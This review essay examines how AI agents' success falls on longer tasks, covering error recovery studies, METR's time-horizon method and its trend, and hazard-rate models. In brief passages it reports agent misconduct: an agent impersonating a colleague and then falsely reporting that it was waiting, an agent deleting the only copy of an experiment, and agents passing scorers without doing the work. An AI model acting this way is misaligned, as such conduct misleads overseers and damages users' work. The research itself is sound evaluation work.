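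Mittal also found that per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and interpreted this as a rising hazard rate. That may partly explain the drop, but the average also includes steps taken after a mistake, which the hazard rate excludes. In the editing task, one wrong edit makes every later version of the text wrong.

The study's projections for real work are unreliable. Mittal takes an average per-step accuracy of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. A 42% success rate over eight steps requires about 90% accuracy per step, and 24% over 100 steps requires 98.6%, so no single accuracy gives both. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models might produce numbers like these, but the paper describes a different calculation.

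One other result seems to contradict the running-sum experiments. When Mittal shortened the history that a model could see, success fell faster as tasks got longer, whereas Gemma3-12B had kept a running sum for longer when it saw fewer turns. The results probably differ because a running sum needs only the latest total, while a model tracking several balances may need its earlier working. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not, but the experiment can't quite show this because shortening the context also removed useful information.

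### Falling faster than the product

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports steeper declines. The researchers built a benchmark, HORIZON, by lengthening tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on it. On the robot tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at longer ones. Independent steps would explain the first drop only if the second-shortest tasks had about twelve times as many steps as the shortest, which is far more than the benchmark's extensions seem to add.

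In the robot tasks, the model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not correct the plan if a cube was misplaced. Combining tasks also adds requirements that none of them has alone. For example, a robot stacking cubes has to avoid knocking over a cylinder it placed earlier. An agent could be perfect at each task separately and still fail the combination, which the product of the separate success rates would not reflect.

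A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories, and Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude from its labels that planning errors and forgotten instructions become the main problems as tasks get longer. In one web task, an agent had to answer three questions about an online shop. It first went to a home page address it had made up, got an error, and tried the same address again. Because this is a failure of planning rather than execution, it is weak evidence about Sinha and colleagues' argument.

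Some of the decline on websites and operating systems may also come from task selection, because the researchers kept only original tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved every time in a baseline run. The model probably solved some of these by luck. Its true success rate on them would then be below 100%, and later runs would have shown some decline even if length made no difference.

Scores on LongCoT were under 10%, even though leading models could handle each step on its own, and it is hard to tell whether those scores are above or below the product of the per-step accuracies. A model that gets 99% of steps right can fairly be said to handle them, but the simple formula predicts that it would complete a 229-step task only 10% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the prediction rises to 80%, so testing the formula requires the exact accuracy on each step.

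### What happens after a first mistake

Agents often succeed despite making mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 command-line tasks and found that the agent had made and then repaired an error in 39% to 44% of them. Sinha and colleagues' definition of horizon length would count all of these runs as failures.

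Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs, most of them on software repairs and command-line tasks. For those two groups, they used labels that marked each step as right or wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3% of the time in software repair and 5% in command-line work. After a wrong step, the next one was wrong 40% of the time in software repair and 58% in command-line work.

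This looks like self-conditioning on a large scale, but nobody inserted these mistakes deliberately, so the pattern could also come from some tasks being harder than others. The labels also count the consequences of a mistake as further mistakes. A language model judged that 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run were new, compared with 39% in the last third.

In runs with at least one mistake, agents still completed 72% of software repairs but only 19% of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test reveals an error the agent has overlooked and a passing test confirms the repair. When there was no error message or other visible fault, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

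These figures allow a rough estimate of how far recovery can raise the success rate above the product of the steps. An average software repair took 28 steps, and at a 3% error rate the chance of a flawless run is 43%. If every flawless run succeeds and so do 72% of the others, the overall success rate is 84%. For a command-line task of 33 steps with a 5.3% error rate, the chance of a flawless run is 17% and the overall success rate is 32%. By this crude estimate, recovery roughly doubles the success rate in both cases, although runs vary in length and some fail without any single clear mistake.

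Newer models seem to recover from errors more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on tasks such as editing documents and browsing the web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs and repaired 46% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, made 343 errors in 339 runs and repaired 66%. Errors per run fell by about half, but unrepaired errors per run fell by two-thirds, from 1.05 to 0.35, so counting only errors would miss a good part of the improvement. Repairing errors also seems to help agents complete tasks, since they completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error and about 20% of those on which they repaired none.

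Recovery rates vary widely between studies. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps in conversations involving tools. Errors that produce no warning are even harder to recover from. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six models detected their own hidden mistakes without a hint in only 20% to 38% of cases, and on average 9 to 42 steps late. In the simulated survival game in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them.

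### Mistakes come early

If the hazard rate were constant, first mistakes would be spread over the whole run, with somewhat more near the beginning because fewer runs reach the later steps without one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them much more concentrated at the start. Of the 1,794 coding-agent runs it examined, 1,184 failed. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The typical failed run became unrecoverable at around step 12 and showed the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16.

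The runs averaged about 35 steps. If the hazard rate had been constant and the same share of runs had failed, the median error would have come at about step 13. Annotators identified the decisive error in hindsight, which may have led them to favour early errors. But the pattern makes sense if the riskiest steps are the early decisions about what the task requires and how to approach it. Making the later, routine steps more accurate would then do little to improve the success rate of these runs.

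Wang and colleagues also found that the error behind the failure typically came early in their 95 failed runs by teams of agents, about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence available to the agents contradicted the error before the run ended, but they rarely acted on it. The paper illustrates this with a run from a different collection, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

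Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements. Some failures were not the agents' mistakes, and no measure of per-step accuracy would predict them. In the larger collection from which most of the 95 runs came, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent directing the others in 26 of one system's 58 runs.

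*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds departures from that model in both directions, and suggests that runs may either go well or derail completely, rather than decline steadily. In a simulated vending-machine business, for example, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely got out.

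The survey gives less reason to expect recovery than the comparison of Claude models does. It describes a study in which the strongest of three models corrected 16.7% of its own errors and the weakest corrected 26.8%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder ones. But those models had no outside feedback, while the agents that Duan and colleagues studied could see the effect of each action on the screen.

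### Why the results disagree

Feedback may explain more of the disagreement than any other factor. The Postman team required every obstacle in its benchmark to be discoverable from the service's documentation or a truthful error message, and its agents succeeded more often than the product of the per-step success rates would predict. In Mittal's account-keeping and editing tasks, models get no signal that their last answer was wrong, and HORIZON's robot plans ran to the end without correction. Success rates in those two studies were close to the product or below it. The studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

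Grading pushes the results in the same direction. A grader that checks only the end result gives full credit even if the agent made an error and repaired it or skipped a step, and it can miss damage. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the grader still counted the task as solved. A grader that required every action to be acceptable would have recorded a lower success rate from the same runs.

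The age of the models probably matters less than it first appears. Eight of Mittal's nine models date from 2024, while most of those in *APIFlow-Bench* date from 2026 and are no doubt better at recovering. But weak models also passed more of the Postman chains than the product of their subtask success rates would predict. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 77% of single subtasks, so it should have passed about 0.5% of the 20-subtask chains. It passed 44%, so something about the chains must account for most of the gap.

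To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could build chains in which the agent has to report the result of every subtask, so that it cannot skip any. They would measure accuracy on each subtask from a correct starting point, with as much history in the context as the full chain would have produced, and multiply the results. They would then grade the full runs in three ways:

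- **Right first time:** every subtask succeeds at the first attempt. A difference between this rate and the product would show that errors within a run depend on one another.
- **Right in the end:** every subtask succeeds, counting repairs. The increase over the first rate is the contribution of recovery.
- **Right result:** only the final answer and final state count. Any further increase comes from lenient grading.

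Running the same chains with and without error messages would show how much recovery depends on feedback. Old and new models would have to attempt the same chains, some made of routine steps and some containing difficult decisions. The test would also need far more than eleven worlds, because with only eleven, one unusually hard world can move the average by up to nine percentage points.

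## The measured growth in the length of task that AI agents complete

Tests such as *APIFlow-Bench* and HORIZON compare agents at a single moment, so they cannot show whether agents are completing longer tasks than before. METR tracks this by giving successive models the same set of tasks and measuring each task's length by how long a human expert takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the *New York Times* compared METR's influential chart of time horizons against release dates to Moore's law, and that the chart encouraged calls to slow AI development.

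### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four stages.

1. METR assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so that a program can score the result. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as two hours long.
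3. An agent attempts each task six times, with limits on its time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which it got past the scoring program without doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time in minutes and *P* the chance of success, the curve is

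ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*),

where *α* reflects how capable the agent is and *β* how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When *P* is 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. An agent with an *α* of 4.2 and a *β* of 0.6, for example, has a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. METR also reads an 80% horizon off this curve, but as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limits, that is not a fully independent estimate.

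To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not the method.

### What human time does and does not measure

An agent with a 10-hour horizon may work for much less than ten hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent may write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise it. The time a task takes a person also doesn't measure how many steps it needs. Two tasks that each take an expert an hour may need very different numbers of commands, and the same task may take one agent ten steps and another fifty.

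The professionals in the comparison have about five years' experience on average, but they see each task for the first time, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may save that person far less than two hours.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, many of which a model consistently completes or consistently fails. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon at the time of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every run, it would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian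 found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and had succeeded at the rates predicted by METR's type of curve. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks a model can do at all, as well as on how often it makes mistakes.

METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

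### The record from 2025 to 2026

METR's first results, published in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues), showed that the horizon of leading models on 170 tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The NeurIPS version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reported that growth might have sped up in 2024.

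In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because an instruction was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

The doubling time depends on the task suite and on the first year of data included. The last column of this table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

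| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either suite, while changing the suite shortens it by about a fifth. Measured growth is faster on the new suite because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks its new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 89-day doubling time is the least certain because it covers the shortest period, and METR gave no error range for it. For models since 2023, the error range on the new suite is 107 to 161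 days.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months, compared with the seven months METR first reported.

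The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
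| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The other figures are METR's January estimates, and those for some recent models are probably a little high. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

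### The suite runs short of hard tasks

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than five times its estimated horizon, while for o3 it is less than twice. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including many that the model fails. It had few that Opus 4.6 failed. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Such results rule out a short horizon but not a very long one.

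Benchmarks of short questions saturate in the same way. METR's suite went from informative to nearly saturated quickly because horizons were growing exponentially. A model with a 12-hour horizon needs only 1.3 doublings to reach 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. At doubling times of 89 to 131 days, that takes four to six months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of task lengths and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, its developer. METR still saw the model occasionally misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

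In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The numbers were rising so fast that by early March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long.

She also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly well, and a project that takes several years of work almost always consists of smaller ones. If most large projects can be divided this way, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by working through the pieces, as Meyerson and colleagues' system did with a million-move puzzle. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month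 project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months.

METR counts a task that divides easily into separate pieces as a shorter task repeated, and tasks that don't divide easily may become rare as they get longer. This makes it hard to extend METR's suite to longer tasks.

### How well does the trend survive checking?

In METR's curve, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The relationship was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was not much harder for AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to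 five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks not used for fitting, their curve predicted success better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their scoring measures, mostly because it did better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The chart therefore probably exaggerates progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since about three of the four doublings between their horizons lie in the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth from o3's two hours to Opus 4.6's 12, because both horizons are well above 30 minutes. That growth took ten months, a doubling time of just under four months. This comparison is rough, because the error range for Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time of two to seven months.

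Nguyen and Fithian question what METR's chart measures, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to minutes, then rescaled the results to compare them with METR's. The two sets of numbers were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the improved horizons. METR's method may in effect measure ability on a set of tasks and express it in hours. The growth in ability is still real, but the hours depend on how difficulty rises with the time humans take on tasks in METR's suite, and that relationship could be steeper or flatter for tasks longer than a day.

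The human times also contain errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the error ranges on horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the successful times, and people who gave up or got the wrong answer might have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

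The doubling time is more robust because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper. With a doubling time between 109 and 131 days, the error changes the date at which models reached a given horizon by four or five months.

An error that grows with task length would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. If experts' estimates for the long tasks are too high, the true growth would be slower. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.5 months.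 Even if the longest tasks were listed at twice their true length, the horizon would still have doubled 6.7 times, or once every 5.2 months.

The past trend is therefore better established than any extrapolation from it. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

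### Weaker results where the work needs judgment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. The November update included new tasks intended to go beyond these, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the tests found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

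One explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever leads to a reward. Rewards are simplest to set up when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

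METR had already seen signs of this. The agents it tested in the original study did worse on messier tasks, and in later work agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organised or documented for a colleague to use. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes people is also not always a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies, one on video understanding and another on a broad range of labour-market tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

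Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. He obtained the longer horizons by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units, so the gap partly reflects that conversion, as well as differences between the tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. This is a more serious problem for the trend, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference in growth persists, METR's doubling time will apply mainly to well-specified work that a computer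 can check.

### Is growing accuracy per step the cause?

The horizon in METR's data grew about 200-fold in three years, the kind of growth Sinha and colleagues would expect from small gains in accuracy per step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post accompanying the paper that introduced the measure, similarly observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

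METR records whether an agent completed the task, not how many of its steps were right, so the trend cannot confirm that accuracy per step caused the growth. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Only greater reliability clearly matches Sinha and colleagues' explanation. Their formula leaves out recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning may produce a better plan rather than more accurate steps.

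A plan with fewer steps can raise an agent's chance of success as much as higher accuracy can. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. Finding a way to do the task in 50 steps would raise that chance to 61%, and so would halving the error rate over the original 100 steps. METR's data would not distinguish the two improvements. Agents already take fewer actions than people on many tasks, so shorter plans could well account for some of the growth in task length.

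New knowledge would change the results differently. An agent that has never learned how a certain file format works may fail a task in all six runs, and a later model that has learned it may succeed in all six. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third, which suggests that new knowledge matters. If per-step accuracy were the only limit, and tasks of the same length had the same number of equally hard steps, far more of those tasks would have had mixed results.

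*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems. It argues that the method's fitted curve is a convenient summary of how success varies with difficulty, but does not measure how a model's reasoning breaks down.

METR's suite also largely lacks the work that best fits Sinha and colleagues' formula, such as processing a thousand invoices. METR would count that as a short task done a thousand times. A company would learn little from a 12-hour horizon about whether an agent can process all thousand without a mistake.

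## Does a constant failure rate explain the measured time horizons?

How agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer may help explain why they fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that the rates fall because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time a task requires. The calculation is the same as in Sinha and colleagues' formula, with human minutes in place of steps.

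### A half-life for AI agents

Under a constant failure rate, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If *h* is the half-life and *t* the length of the task, the chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, or a 1.2% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. It should therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

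A constant failure rate can describe tasks with unequal steps, because an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or a 20-minute piece followed by forty one-minute pieces. It also explains why an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. That predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured 15 minutes, which is 0.25 times the 50% horizon. The disagreement is small, since a constant rate predicts 84% success on 15-minute tasks instead of 80%. Some of it may come from a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, which METR says had generally lowered 80% horizons.

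Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. His curves had one adjustable parameter per agent instead of METR's two, and they fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He regarded this as suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The inference about recovery is doubtful. In Wang and colleagues' model of repair, an agent that repairs ten errors out of eleven still has a nearly constant failure rate, and therefore a half-life, because only unrepaired errors count towards the rate.

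### Why horizons at different success rates could grow together

If the failure rate halves, the horizon doubles at every success rate. METR's original estimates fit this well. Ord notes that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. A failure rate that halved every seven months would produce both trends.

The model also predicts how long a company would have to wait for more reliable agents. This table shows how long each horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, assuming either the seven-month doubling time that Ord used or METR's more recent estimate of 131 days.

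| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 26 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 41 months |

If agents complete eight-hour tasks 50% of the time today, then at the faster pace they would complete them 99% of the time in a little over two years. This forecast depends heavily on the failure rate being constant, because it uses success rates near 50% to predict those near 100%.

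### The case for a falling rate

METR's data on people already looked different from what a constant failure rate predicts. Ord observed that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would complete only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure may change over time. The chance of success is

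exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *s* sets the overall scale and *k* is the shape. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If *k* is below 1, it falls. At a shape of 0.6, for example, the rate drops by 24% every time *t* doubles.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reported in February that Hamilton had changed his mind because the shape was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. By his account, the shapes for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the shape for humans was about 0.37. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

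Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but the shape parameter of their Weibull curves hardly changed. Lowering the failure rate without changing the shape still lengthens every horizon by the same factor, which is consistent with the matching doubling times at 50% and 80%.

If the failure rate falls during a task, the horizon can double without the rate being halved. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a fuller version of Ord's original essay, claims that dividing the rate by some factor throughout a task multiplies every horizon by that factor, whether or not the rate is constant. This is true only for a constant rate. With a shape of 0.6, halving the rate throughout makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. When horizons at different success levels double in the same time, the success curve is stretching without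 changing shape, but this doesn't show how quickly the failure rate is falling from one model to the next.

### What the shape means for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 320 minutes on METR's revised task suite. The table compares three curves that pass through that point. The last is a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, with a slope chosen so that the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles.

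| | Constant rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 4.6 minutes | 17 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 49 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 103 minutes | 48 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Success at 320 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 640 minutes | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at 1,280 minutes | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The 99% horizon under the constant rate is 320 minutes × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 4.6 minutes. The Weibull curve raises the ratio of logarithms to the power 1/0.6 before multiplying by 320 minutes, which gives 17 seconds.

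Suppose two agents have the same 50% horizon, but one has a constant failure rate and the other's rate falls during a task. The agent with the falling rate must start with a higher rate, so it is less reliable on short tasks, though more reliable on very long ones. Someone who needs 99% reliability would do better with the constant-rate agent.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data best. They give nearly the same results for long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

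### Why the data cannot settle the high-reliability horizons

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard one. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate even a separate slope for each model. The curves are also hard to tell apart outside METR's suite. On the mathematical programming problems of *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, exponential decay and METR's method ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

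The curves differ most where a model almost always succeeds, and telling them apart there would take a much larger benchmark. In its January note, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length.

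A model might also have some small chance of failing any task, however short. One of the alternatives that METR tried allowed for a 0.5% failure rate on even the easiest tasks, based loosely on how often people make mistakes at trivial work. An agent with this minimum failure rate would have no 99.9% horizon. Neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic curve includes such a minimum, since both approach a 100% success rate as tasks get shorter.

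Occasional failures on easy tasks also distort the horizons that METR does publish. Its curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's results.

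This may help explain an odd result for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, compared with 0.32 for a constant failure rate and 0.15 for a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. Ord expected the model to have a lower shape parameter, closer to that of humans, which would have explained the gap perfectly. But Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models, which puzzled Ord. He suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

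The definition of an 80% horizon is also disputed. It could be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, which is lower because a few very hard tasks at each length reduce the overall success rate. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

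Moss first took METR's horizons to describe tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew this claim after METR staff replied that their curve uses the results of all tasks at each length. A statistician working with METR had built a model similar to Moss's. His 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter than METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths are only estimates. The success rate over all tasks is more useful to someone giving an agent a new task, but these two attempts to calculate it differ by far more than a year's progress at METR's long-run rate.

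### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling failure rate suggests an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. METR's data can't show this, because METR compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different, two-hour tasks.

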